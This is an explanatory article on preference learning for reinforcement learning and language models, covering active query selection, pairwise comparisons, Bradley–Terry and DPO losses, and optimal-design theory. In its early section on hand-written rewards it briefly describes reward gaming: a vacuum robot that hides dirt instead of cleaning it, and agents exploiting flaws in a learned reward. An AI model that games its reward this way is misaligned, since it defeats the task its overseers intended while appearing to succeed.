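# Active querying and pairwise trajectory comparison for learning human preferences

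## Two ways to learn what people prefer, and how they overlap

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a goal from people's judgements of behaviour. Much of it is used in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. A reward function gives a numerical score to what happens when the agent acts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Normally a programmer writes the reward function. In preference learning, a computer fits it to people's answers, usually about which of two samples of behaviour is better.

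Active querying and bulk collection differ in how they choose which samples to show people. In active querying, software estimates how much it would learn from each possible question and asks the most useful one. In bulk collection, people compare pairs drawn without regard to what the system has already learned. Most active methods also ask for pairwise comparisons, so a method can be both active and pairwise.

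### Why the reward comes from people

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) identifies four problems with writing a reward function by hand. First, an agent can collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera registers no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, the reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these purposes conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms cannot handle, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite one. Fourth, when objectives compete, the designer may not know the right trade-off between them.

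People can also demonstrate a task, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations. This requires someone who can perform the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Having a person score every action would avoid this problem, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score.

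Christiano and colleagues' solution was a loop, and most later work keeps its outline. In one of their examples, a robot cleans a table. The current controller makes some attempts, and software cuts short clips from the recordings. A labeller (whoever answers the questions) watches two clips and picks the better one. Training then adjusts a reward model, here a neural network that scores behaviour, until its scores agree with the answers collected so far. The controller trains against those scores and makes new attempts, and the loop repeats. In their system, controller training, labelling and reward-model training ran at the same time, so the controller did not wait for the labeller, and people judged less than 1% of its interactions with its environment.

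Repeating the queries as the agent learns matters because its early behaviour is bad. A reward model fitted only to a robot's first clumsy attempts to wipe a table has no data on clean tables, and may score one wrongly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting answers throughout training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

### The things people compare

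Preference learning can compare behaviour at several scales. An action preference is between two moves from the same situation. If a glass is standing in a spill, for example, the robot could lift the glass first or wipe around it. A state preference is between two situations, such as a table with wet streaks and a table with crumbs heaped at the edge. A trajectory preference is between two complete attempts, from the first movement to the last. A clip is a short piece of a trajectory, such as a second or two of wiping. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) note in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that judging clips takes less effort than judging full trajectories.

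Formally, these are less different than they look. Wirth and colleagues show that an action preference is a preference between two trajectories one step long, and that a state preference amounts to saying that the best action in one state beats every action available in the other. With longer trajectories, the algorithm also has to determine which moments led to the preference. If one attempt began with a filthy table and the other with a nearly clean one, the preference may reflect the starting point rather than the wiping. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle different starting states for whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues' clips generally began from different states, yet their agents still learned.

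For language models, the item is a text response, and a labeller picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. In their running example, a user asks who is president of South Africa, and the labeller prefers an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa, with a caution that things may have changed, to one that gives only the name "Jacob Zuma".

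### From answers to a reward

To turn choices into scores, most of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write *R*(A) for the total reward of item A, which for a clip is the sum of the rewards of its individual steps. The model sets the probability that a labeller prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If two clips are equally good, the predicted chance that the labeller picks clip A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Chess ratings likewise use the gap between two players' points to predict one player's chance of winning. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons can't determine a reward's absolute level.

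Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L=-\sum_{(A,B)}\big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

where *μ*<sub>A</sub> is 1 and *μ*<sub>B</sub> is 0 if the labeller chose A. Christiano and colleagues entered a half for each when the labeller called a tie, and dropped the pair when the labeller could not compare the clips. Suppose the model puts A ahead by 1. An answer of A adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer of B adds 1.31. With A ahead by 3 the figures are 0.05 and 3.05, so a confident mistake is expensive. If 73 labellers in 100 choose A, the loss on that pair is lowest when the difference is almost exactly 1.

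People also make mistakes that don't depend on the difference in reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This assumption lowers the 95% above to 91%, and the predicted probability can't exceed 95% however large the difference in reward is.

Applied to language models, the loop goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe, developers first fine-tune a model on answers written by people, then fit a reward model to compared responses, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. The best policy under that penalised objective has a known form, in which a response's reward equals a constant *β* times the logarithm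 of how much more probable the trained model *π* makes the response than the starting model *π*<sub>ref</sub> does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to one prompt meet in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the response the labeller preferred and *y*<sub>l</sub> the other:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

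Here *x* is the prompt and *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO and RLHF both need compared pairs, so the question of which pairs to label arises in both.

### The form of the answer and the choice of the question

Designers of these systems decide what kind of answer to request and how to pick the items they ask about. These two decisions are easy to confuse. The answer can be a comparison of two items, a rating of one item on a scale, or a ranking of several. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis on robot learning, covers each decision in a separate chapter, and examples exist for every combination.

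For comparisons, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) drew clips uniformly at random in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, whereas Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, constructed each query to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. For ratings, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) has a person rate every trajectory in the set, which leaves nothing to select. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had an expert give numerical ratings only to the robot grasps the reward model was unsure about. For rankings, *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) picks each set of items for the information its ordering is expected to yield, whereas Brown and colleagues (2019) inferred a reward from a ranking over a pool of demonstrations,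 without selecting which items to rank.

| Form of answer | Questions not selected for information | Questions actively selected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Ibarz and colleagues: random clips | Sadigh and colleagues: queries that eliminate the most candidate rewards |
| Rating | *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*: every trajectory graded | Daniel and colleagues: grades only where the model is unsure |
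| Ranking | Brown and colleagues: one ranking over a pool of demonstrations | *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*: sets picked for expected information |

"Active" is a column of this table and "pairwise" is a row. Testing an active comparison method against a random one shows the effect of how questions are chosen. Testing ratings against pairwise comparisons shows the effect of the form of the answer, provided the selection rule stays the same.

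In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested ratings against comparisons, using the same method to select queries for both. They objected that a comparison yields a single bit and cannot express "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" They trained two simulated walking robots with a simulated teacher and selected queries by ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several reward models trained on the same labels. On the two-legged robot, with 1,000 queries, ratings on a scale of five or six classes beat comparisons. On the four-legged robot, with 2,000 queries, ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons and finer scales did worse, possibly because of where the researchers had set the boundaries between classes. The form of the answer evidently matters by itself, but a finer scale does not always give better results. The same number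 of queries also doesn't take quite the same amount of work, since a rating involves watching one clip and a comparison two.

A plain two-way choice conveys at most one bit of information. A five-point rating can convey up to 2.3 bits and a full ranking of four items up to 4.6, if the labeller can use the extra options reliably. To argue for ratings, Daniel and colleagues cite psychological experiments that measured human capacity at between 1.6 and 3.9 bits for judgements along one dimension. They also acknowledge that people's ratings are noisy and that people judge better in relative terms than in absolute ones.

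### Uncertainty that labels can remove, and noise that they cannot

Active querying depends on identifying what the reward model has yet to learn, and a prediction of 50% is not enough to do that. For example, an ensemble of reward models can have an average prediction of 50% on two pairs of table-wiping clips for different reasons. On the first pair, all the models give both clips the same reward. On the second, half of the models put clip A ahead by 3 and half put clip B ahead by 3. An answer about the first pair does not help determine which models are right, because they all predicted 50%. An answer about the second shifts the odds between the two halves from even to about 20 to 1, a gain of about 0.7 bits.

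Statisticians call the ignorance in the second pair epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty. They call the coin toss in the first pair aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the labeller's answers that more labels can measure but not reduce. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that one common selection rule does not distinguish between the two. It favours pairs whose predicted answers are most random on average, and so steers labellers towards near-ties, which are the hardest pairs to judge. Daniel and colleagues guarded against this error by skipping the question when the model's uncertainty about a grasp was low relative to their estimate of the noise in the expert's ratings.

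Noise can be useful, however, because under the Bradley–Terry model, how often labellers disagree about a pair reveals how large the difference in reward is. A perfectly consistent labeller would reveal only the order, and Kaufmann and colleagues observe that an order may not be enough to recover the true reward function. The model also treats all labellers as equally noisy, but real annotators differ in reliability. One remedy that Liu and colleagues review multiplies the reward difference by a reliability factor for each annotator.

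### What a label costs

Researchers usually report efficiency as the number of labels a method needs, which leaves out how long each label takes. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had people judge whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time because their contractors answered the average query in 3 to 5 seconds. Comparing label counts is therefore risky when methods ask people to judge different kinds of items.

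Selecting a question also takes computation, and sometimes a person has to wait for it. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a direct trade-off between the number of queries and the time needed to generate each one, and proposes generating queries in batches to balance the two. Ibarz and colleagues wanted to select clips by uncertainty, but found that the ensemble this required slowed the reward model's updates and did no better than random selection.

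Learning preferences also requires knowledge from both the labeller and the designer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors worked from a task description of one or two sentences, while a demonstrator has to know how to do the task. Many active methods maintain a probability distribution over possible reward functions, which Kaufmann and colleagues consider hard to sustain in complex domains without strong assumptions, such as a reward that is a weighted sum of a few features. The designer then has to supply those features. Daniel and colleagues took theirs as given, as designers of reward functions usually do, but a low label count from such a method leaves out the work of engineering them.

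## How many labels a good choice of question can save in theory

### One unknown weight and a perfectly consistent labeller

Suppose a table-wiping robot's reward is *w* × cleanliness + (1 − *w*) × speed, and the only unknown is the weight *w*, which lies between 0 and 1. A labeller compares a slow, thorough clip with a quick, careless one. If the thorough clip leads by *a* units of cleanliness and trails by *b* units of speed, a perfectly consistent labeller picks it exactly when *w* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). Each answer shows whether *w* is above or below a threshold, and the choice of clips sets it.

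The best first question has a threshold of 0.5, because either answer eliminates half of the interval. Each later question halves what is left, so seven answers narrow the interval to 1/128, just under 0.01. Random thresholds take many more questions, since most of them soon fall outside the remaining interval, where the answer is already known. If *w* is equally likely to be anywhere, *n* random thresholds leave an expected width of 2/(*n* + 2), so reaching 0.01 takes 198 questions. Spacing the thresholds evenly reduces this to 99, even with every question fixed in advance, and choosing each threshold based on the earlier answers reduces it to seven.

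The gap grows with the precision required. Reaching a width of 0.001 takes 10 questions by halving and 1,998 at random. In general, a width of *ε* takes about log₂(1/*ε*) questions by halving and 2/*ε* at random. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, applies the same search to finding how a practitioner trades off two kinds of error, such as missed diseases and false alarms. More weights require more questions, and finding ten weights to within 0.01 each takes at least 67 two-way answers, since each answer carries at most one bit. Sadigh and colleagues' rule of eliminating as many candidate rewards as possible extends halving to problems with several weights.

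### What noise does to the saving

Now let the labeller follow the Bradley–Terry model. Write *x* for the feature difference between items A and B (how much more cleanliness, speed and so on A has) and *θ* for the unknown weights. The reward difference is *θ*·*x*, and the chance that the labeller picks A is *p* = *σ*(*θ*·*x*). Let *y* be 1 if the labeller picks A and 0 otherwise, so that the log-probability of the answer is *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*). Differentiating this with respect to the weights gives (*y* − *p*)*x*, and differentiating again gives −*p*(1 − *p*)*xx*ᵀ. Without the minus sign, this is the Fisher information of one comparison:

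$$I(\theta)=p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$$

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer determines the weights. The outer product *xx*ᵀ is a square table with a row and a column for each feature, and its nonzero entries show which weights the pair tests. If two clips differ only in cleanliness, every entry involving speed is zero. Information from separate labels adds up. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than the inverse of the total.

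For a given feature difference, the value of a label depends on how predictable the answer is:

| Chance that the labeller picks A | *p*(1 − *p*) | Labels needed to match one toss-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 25 |

Two identical clips are also a toss-up, but their feature difference is zero, so the answer carries no information about the weights.

Since *p*(1 − *p*) is at most ¼, *n* labels supply at most *nL*²/4 of information in any direction if no feature difference is longer than *L*, so the standard error is at least 2/(*L*√*n*). Information from randomly chosen questions also grows in proportion to *n*, provided the pool includes questions that test every weight. The error therefore shrinks as 1/√*n* with or without selection, and selection improves only the constant factor.

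In the robot example, let *a* + *b* be 10 for every pair and let the true weight be 0.5. Each label then gives 100*p*(1 − *p*) of information about *w*. With a threshold of 0.5, this is 25 per label, so reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes 400 labels, plus a few at the start to find the right region. Random thresholds average 9.9 per label and need about 1,010 labels. Noise therefore reduces the saving from 28-fold to 2.5-fold. If *a* + *b* is 40, the labeller is much more decisive, and the two methods need 25 and 250 labels, a tenfold saving.

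Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, calculated how many labels uncertainty sampling saves in logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Uncertainty sampling labels the items whose predictions are closest to 50%. Compared with random selection, it reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly ¼ divided by the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the pool, where *p* is the model's predicted probability for an item. If these probabilities are accurate and the data are suitably symmetrical, the factor lies between 1/(4*E*) and 1/(2*E*), where *E* is the share of labels that even the best-fitting model gets wrong. The saving is therefore at most twofold when *E* is 25%, and between fivefold and tenfold when *E* is 5%.

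On 21 real classification datasets, Mussmann and Liang found that random selection needed at least three times as many labels as uncertainty sampling whenever the error was below 10%. On artificial data with two heavily overlapping groups, the saving never reached 10%. When the groups were well apart, 200 selected labels were as useful as 1,000 random ones. These were ordinary classification problems, but the formula is also useful for checking claims about preferences. According to Stanford's slides, well-chosen comparisons could save 80% of annotation cost. By Mussmann and Liang's upper bound, this fivefold reduction is possible only if the reward model could eventually agree with at least 90% of the labels.

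### D-optimal design and its use on language models

With several weights, the total information is a matrix, and a selection rule has to reduce it to one number. The inverse of the matrix describes an ellipsoid of plausible weights, which is long in the directions that few labels have tested. D-optimal design picks the pairs that maximise the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid. Other criteria include A-optimal design, which minimises the average variance of the weights, and G-optimal design, which minimises the largest variance among the model's predictions.

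If *Σ* is the current covariance of the weights, adding one pair raises the logarithm of the determinant by

$$\log\big(1+p(1-p)\,x^{\top}\Sigma x\big)$$

The term *x*ᵀ*Σx* is the variance of the estimated reward difference. Suppose the variance is 4 for the cleanliness weight and 0.25 for the speed weight. If both answers are predicted to be equally likely, a question about clips that differ by one unit of cleanliness gains 0.69, and a question about clips that differ by one unit of speed gains 0.06. Even when one answer to the cleanliness question has a predicted probability of 90%, the question gains 0.31, five times as much as the speed question. One answer to the first cleanliness question halves that weight's variance, so asking it again gains only 0.41. The rule therefore spreads questions across features without being told to. It is closely related to information gain, which some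 robot-learning methods maximise directly.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal design to reward models for language models. Such a reward model is a neural network whose score is a weighted sum of the outputs of its last hidden layer, so they used those outputs in place of known features. Their rule balances covering a wide range of differences between responses against asking about pairs whose outcome is uncertain. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. Searching every possible batch of pairs would take far too long, so they start with all the candidates included, calculate how strongly the determinant depends on each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest effect.

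The experiments compared eight selection methods on responses from three open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. In each round, the software drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and sampled 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs. It then selected between 125 and 1,000 of those pairs for labelling and retrained the reward model. Existing open-source reward models supplied the labels in place of people. The tests measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each unseen prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was.

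D-optimal selection beat the alternatives, which included choosing comparisons with predictions closest to 50% and choosing those with the largest predicted reward gaps. It also varied less between runs. Both results held whether or not it took account of labels from earlier rounds. (Large quality gaps can still be useful for training the language model itself, rather than the reward model.) Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved D-optimal selection further. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, because the reward model was a small network on top of ready-made embeddings, which are a language model's numerical summaries of text.

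The results are good evidence that the choice of selection rule matters when all the labels come from one source with one standard. A group of people will be less uniform, and according to Mussmann and Liang's analysis, selection saves fewer labels when the labels are noisier.

### Label counts that depend on the difficulty of the pairs

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about all the weights, but some pairs have a clear winner long before the weights are known precisely. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built two algorithms on this observation. Both use a confidence interval for each pair's reward difference. Whatever the interval's width, the better response is clear if the interval is entirely above zero, and the pair needs more labels if the interval contains zero.

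After a warm-up, the first algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it distributes labels to shrink the intervals of the undecided pairs, drops every pair whose estimated reward difference exceeds a cut-off, and then halves the cut-off. At the end, it collects fresh labels for the pairs it queried in those rounds, because the statistical guarantee doesn't cover a final model fitted to questions chosen based on earlier answers.

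Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, the final model orders every pair correctly. Apart from logarithmic factors and start-up costs, the number of labels it needs is proportional to

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_{x}\frac{x^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}x}{(\theta\cdot x)^2}$$

Here *λ* is the share of labels that goes to each pair, and *H*(*λ*) is the average Fisher information per label under those shares. The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's reward difference, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. The formula uses the shares that make the largest ratio as small as possible, so a collection of clear-cut pairs has a low *ρ*\* and needs few labels.

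Earlier guarantees for active preference learning were worst-case bounds, typically with an error of order *d*/√*T* after *T* labels, where *d* is the number of features. These bounds are the same whether the collection of pairs is easy or hard. Many also bound a different error, the reward lost by choosing the response that the learned model ranks first. A model can lose no reward this way and still rank the third-best response above the second-best.

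Zhao and Jun work through a case in which each of *d* pairs tests a separate weight. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number *ε*. A G-optimal method divides its labels almost equally among the pairs, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as *d*/*ε*². Their method stops asking about the easy pairs, and its total grows as *d* + 1/*ε*². With 20 pairs and an *ε* of 0.1, these expressions come to 2,000 and 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

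A near-tie needs many labels under any rule for choosing questions. At a reward difference of 0.1, labellers choose the better response 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 answers to put the estimate two standard errors from zero. Collecting that many labels is of doubtful value when the two responses are almost equally good, but the guarantee requires it because an error on a near-tie counts as much as an error on an obvious pair.

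Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any equally reliable method needs. The leading term of their own method's label count matches this bound up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the pair with the most predictable answer. The constant is about 3 if no answer is more than 95% predictable, and about 19 if some are 99.3% predictable.

If near-ties never occur, a stricter target for the agent's performance may need no extra labels, apart from logarithmic factors. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) have a labeller judge single actions as good or bad, and assume that the chance of a correct answer always exceeds 50% by a fixed margin. For an expert who is right at least 80% of the time, the margin is 30 percentage points. With a fixed margin, enough answers settle each judgement, whatever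 the performance target. The Bradley–Terry model has no such margin, because the chance that the labeller prefers the option with the higher reward approaches 50% as the two rewards approach each other.

Zhao and Jun used their second, greedy algorithm for their experiments on Anthropic's preference data. For each pair, it subtracts the size of the estimated reward difference from the half-width of the confidence interval, then selects the pair with the largest result for labelling. They fitted a linear reward model to fixed features from Gemma 2 2B. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal selection started well and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. They also used each reward model to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts,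 with two other reward models as judges. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at three label budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero.

A practical version of the round-based algorithm was tested on 100 artificial pairs, 60 with large reward differences and 40 with small ones. It settled more pairs than the alternatives at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, or about 100 and 200 per pair. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it concentrated on the hard pairs, which shared a direction, and neglected the others. The theory depends on getting an independent answer each time a question is repeated, but each pair in the Anthropic data has one fixed label.

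### When the assumptions fail

All of these calculations depend on a correct model of how people answer. If labellers answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the *p*(1 − *p*) factor falls from 0.25 to 0.20 for a pair with *p* = 0.5, but from 0.0099 to 0.0014 for a pair with *p* = 0.99. Such lapses strengthen the case for choosing close pairs. But if people can't perceive small differences and guess, their answers on close pairs provide no information, and a rule based on the Bradley–Terry model will keep selecting those pairs.

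A wrong model can also change the final weights. Mussmann and Liang had to assume that their model was accurate near the 50% boundary to ensure that uncertainty sampling and random selection arrive at the same weights. Labellers also differ in reliability, so Liu and colleagues describe methods that select the pair and the labeller together.

The features also have to include what people care about. If the table-wiping robot's features are cleanliness and speed but its owner mainly objects to noise, the software can estimate *w* very precisely without ever testing for noise. Zhao and Jun kept the language model's features frozen so that their theory would apply. Shen and colleagues' features change each time the network is retrained, and their determinant measures uncertainty only about the last layer's weights. They acknowledge that their method depends on a well-trained embedding model.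 Liu and colleagues say that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

Finally, the candidate pool has to contain informative pairs. If every pair of clips in the pool has a threshold below 0.3 and *w* is 0.5, no selection rule can narrow the interval beyond 0.3 to 1. Shen and colleagues enlarged their pool by allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts, which raised the number of possible pairs in a round from 22,500 to about 25 million. Although the software still processed only 20,000 pairs at a time, learning became more efficient in most cases, whichever selection method they used.

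A robot has to act to produce its pool. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm that collects all the trajectories before anyone answers a question. It first explores to learn how the environment responds to actions. It then repeatedly picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and runs both to record a pair of trajectories. Labellers receive all the pairs together, so they don't have to wait while the robot moves. Like the 99 evenly spaced thresholds, the questions are chosen for coverage and don't depend on the answers.

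The number of labels the algorithm needs to get within *ε* of the best achievable reward grows as *κ*²*d*²/*ε*², where *d* is again the number of features. For an earlier algorithm, which alternated between acting and asking, the number of labels also grew with the square of the number of states in the environment. Both need about the same number of trajectories, but in Zhan and colleagues' version a larger environment requires more exploration by the robot and no more labels from people.

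The factor *κ* is roughly the largest possible value of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) for any pair. It is 4 if every pair is a toss-up, 150 if total rewards can differ by 5, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. Long trajectories can differ by that much, which makes the guaranteed label count very large. Zhan and colleagues show that comparing single actions reduces the problem, because one bad action usually lowers the total reward only slightly if the agent acts well afterwards. The labeller then has to judge each action by what the best possible continuation would achieve.

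## Robots that choose each question for one user

A household robot may have only one person to learn from, and that person won't answer thousands of questions. Active querying methods for robots are therefore designed to work with tens or low hundreds of labels. Most summarise each trajectory in a few numbers, such as average speed or distance to an obstacle, and learn how much the user cares about each one.

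### Comparing each attempt with the best so far

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind. An expert can tell whether a swarm is behaving well but would struggle to write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. In their method, the robot tries a policy, and the expert says whether the result is better than the best attempt so far. The software then updates its model of the expert's preferences and searches for another policy to try.

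The software groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each attempt by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. The attempt's score is a weighted sum of these fractions. After a few answers, many sets of weights still fit what the user has said. For each set, the software takes the candidate's score or the score of the best attempt so far, whichever is higher, and then averages the results across all the sets.

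Suppose the best attempt so far scores 5 whatever the weights. The robot can fall back on that attempt if a candidate scores lower, so a candidate equally likely to score 6 or 4 gets an average of 5.5, and one equally likely to score 9 or 1 gets an average of 7. The rule therefore favours the riskier candidate, since a failure uses up only one question. Averaging over every possible set of weights would take too long, so Akrour and colleagues used two representative sets, one fitted as if the expert had preferred the candidate and the other as if the expert had rejected it.

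They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the mountain car task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In the cancer task, the policy sets a patient's drug dose each month for a year, and higher doses shrink the tumour but are more toxic. A program stood in for the expert, choosing the car that reached the top sooner and the patient with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end.

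For comparison, the researchers gave an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm an expert demonstration. It found the best policy in its second iteration on the cancer task and after an average of seven iterations on the mountain car task. APRIL, which had no demonstration, matched it after 15 iterations on both tasks, with one ranking per iteration. CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that searches by trial and error, did not match it within the number of trials allowed. Akrour and colleagues concluded that a couple of dozen yes-or-no answers can be enough.

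Neither task included a run with randomly chosen policies, so it is unclear how much of this came from choosing the questions well. The only random baseline was in an artificial problem, where the software looked for the best of 1,000 points by comparing them in pairs. Random selection caught up with the active rule as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

### A belief about the user's weights

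Most later work on robots started from Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 method. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes how it works.

First, a designer chooses the features. The four features for a driving simulator were distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading, and distance to the other car. The reward of a trajectory *ξ* is a weighted sum of its features, *R*(*ξ*) = *w*·*φ*(*ξ*), and the software has to find the weights *w*. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory is better, so the software only considers weight vectors of length 1 or less.

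Next, the software sets up a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible weights. After each answer it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w\mid \text{answer})\;\propto\;P(\text{answer}\mid w)\,p(w)$$

The first factor on the right comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the user picks trajectory A. This answer had a probability of 88% under weights that score A higher by 2, and 12% under weights that score it lower by 2. The update therefore multiplies the odds of the first weights relative to the second by about seven. The belief has no simple formula, so the software represents it with 1,000 weight vectors, which it draws using a random walk that visits likely vectors more often.

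Finally, the software constructs the next pair of trajectories by searching over starting positions and two sequences of actions for the pair that scores highest under its selection rule. It optimizes only the next question because finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general.

### Volume removal and its flaw

Sadigh and colleagues' selection rule is called volume removal. An answer multiplies the probability of each weight vector by *P*(answer | *w*), which is less than 1, so the total probability shrinks until the software rescales it. The volume removed is the amount of shrinkage. The user could give either answer, so the rule picks the pair for which the smaller of the two possible removals is as large as possible:

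$$\max_{A,B}\;\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A\succ B\mid w)],\;\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B\succ A\mid w)]\big\}$$

If the user never made mistakes, this rule would be the halving strategy. With a noisy user, it can fail completely. Bıyık proved that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the highest possible score. Every weight vector predicts a 50% chance of each answer, so either answer halves the probability of every vector, and the pair scores 0.5. No pair can score higher, because the two averages in the formula always add up to 1. But after the probabilities are rescaled, the belief is exactly what it was before the question, so the robot has learned nothing.

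According to Bıyık, the rule works in practice only because the search tends to stop at a local optimum before it finds a pair of identical trajectories. Even so, it often produces pairs that are nearly indistinguishable. Sadigh and colleagues proved that asking one question at a time removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy if the user answers three times as many questions. But identical pairs remove volume too, so this result doesn't guarantee that the software learns anything.

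### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Write *h*(*p*) for the entropy, in bits, of an answer that is A with probability *p*. It is 1 when *p* is 50% and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. If *p*<sub>w</sub> is the probability of A under weights *w*, the gain is

$$h\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[h(p_w)\big]$$

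The first term is how unpredictable the user's answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the software knew the weights. The difference is how much the software can expect to learn about the weights from the answer.

Suppose only two hypotheses about the weights are left, and they are equally likely:

| Chance of A under hypothesis 1 | Chance of A under hypothesis 2 | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
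|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the overall chance of A is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. In the first row, both hypotheses predict 50%, so the second term is also 1 bit and the answer provides no information. In the second row, they predict 90% and 10%, so the second term is only 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits. An answer of A then moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favour of hypothesis 1. Volume removal gives these two questions the same score, and it scores the uninformative question in the first row above the informative one in the third.

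The second term also tends to steer the rule away from questions that are hard to answer, because it is high when the user would have no clear preference under any of the hypotheses. Information gain takes the whole belief about the weights into account, unlike a calculation based on Fisher information at a single estimate. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* uses information gain instead of volume removal because it had given consistently better results in earlier experiments.

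### Starting from a demonstration

A robot can learn from far fewer questions if the user first demonstrates the task, even imperfectly. Bıyık tested this with simulated users in three tasks, which were driving, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a target with a robot arm. The software used one demonstration to set its initial belief and then asked 10 questions chosen by volume removal. Without the demonstration, it needed 30 questions to learn the weights equally well for driving, 35 for the spacecraft, and 20 for the arm.

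More demonstrations didn't always help. On the arm task, three were worse than one, because good demonstrations were hard to produce and the poor ones led the software to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

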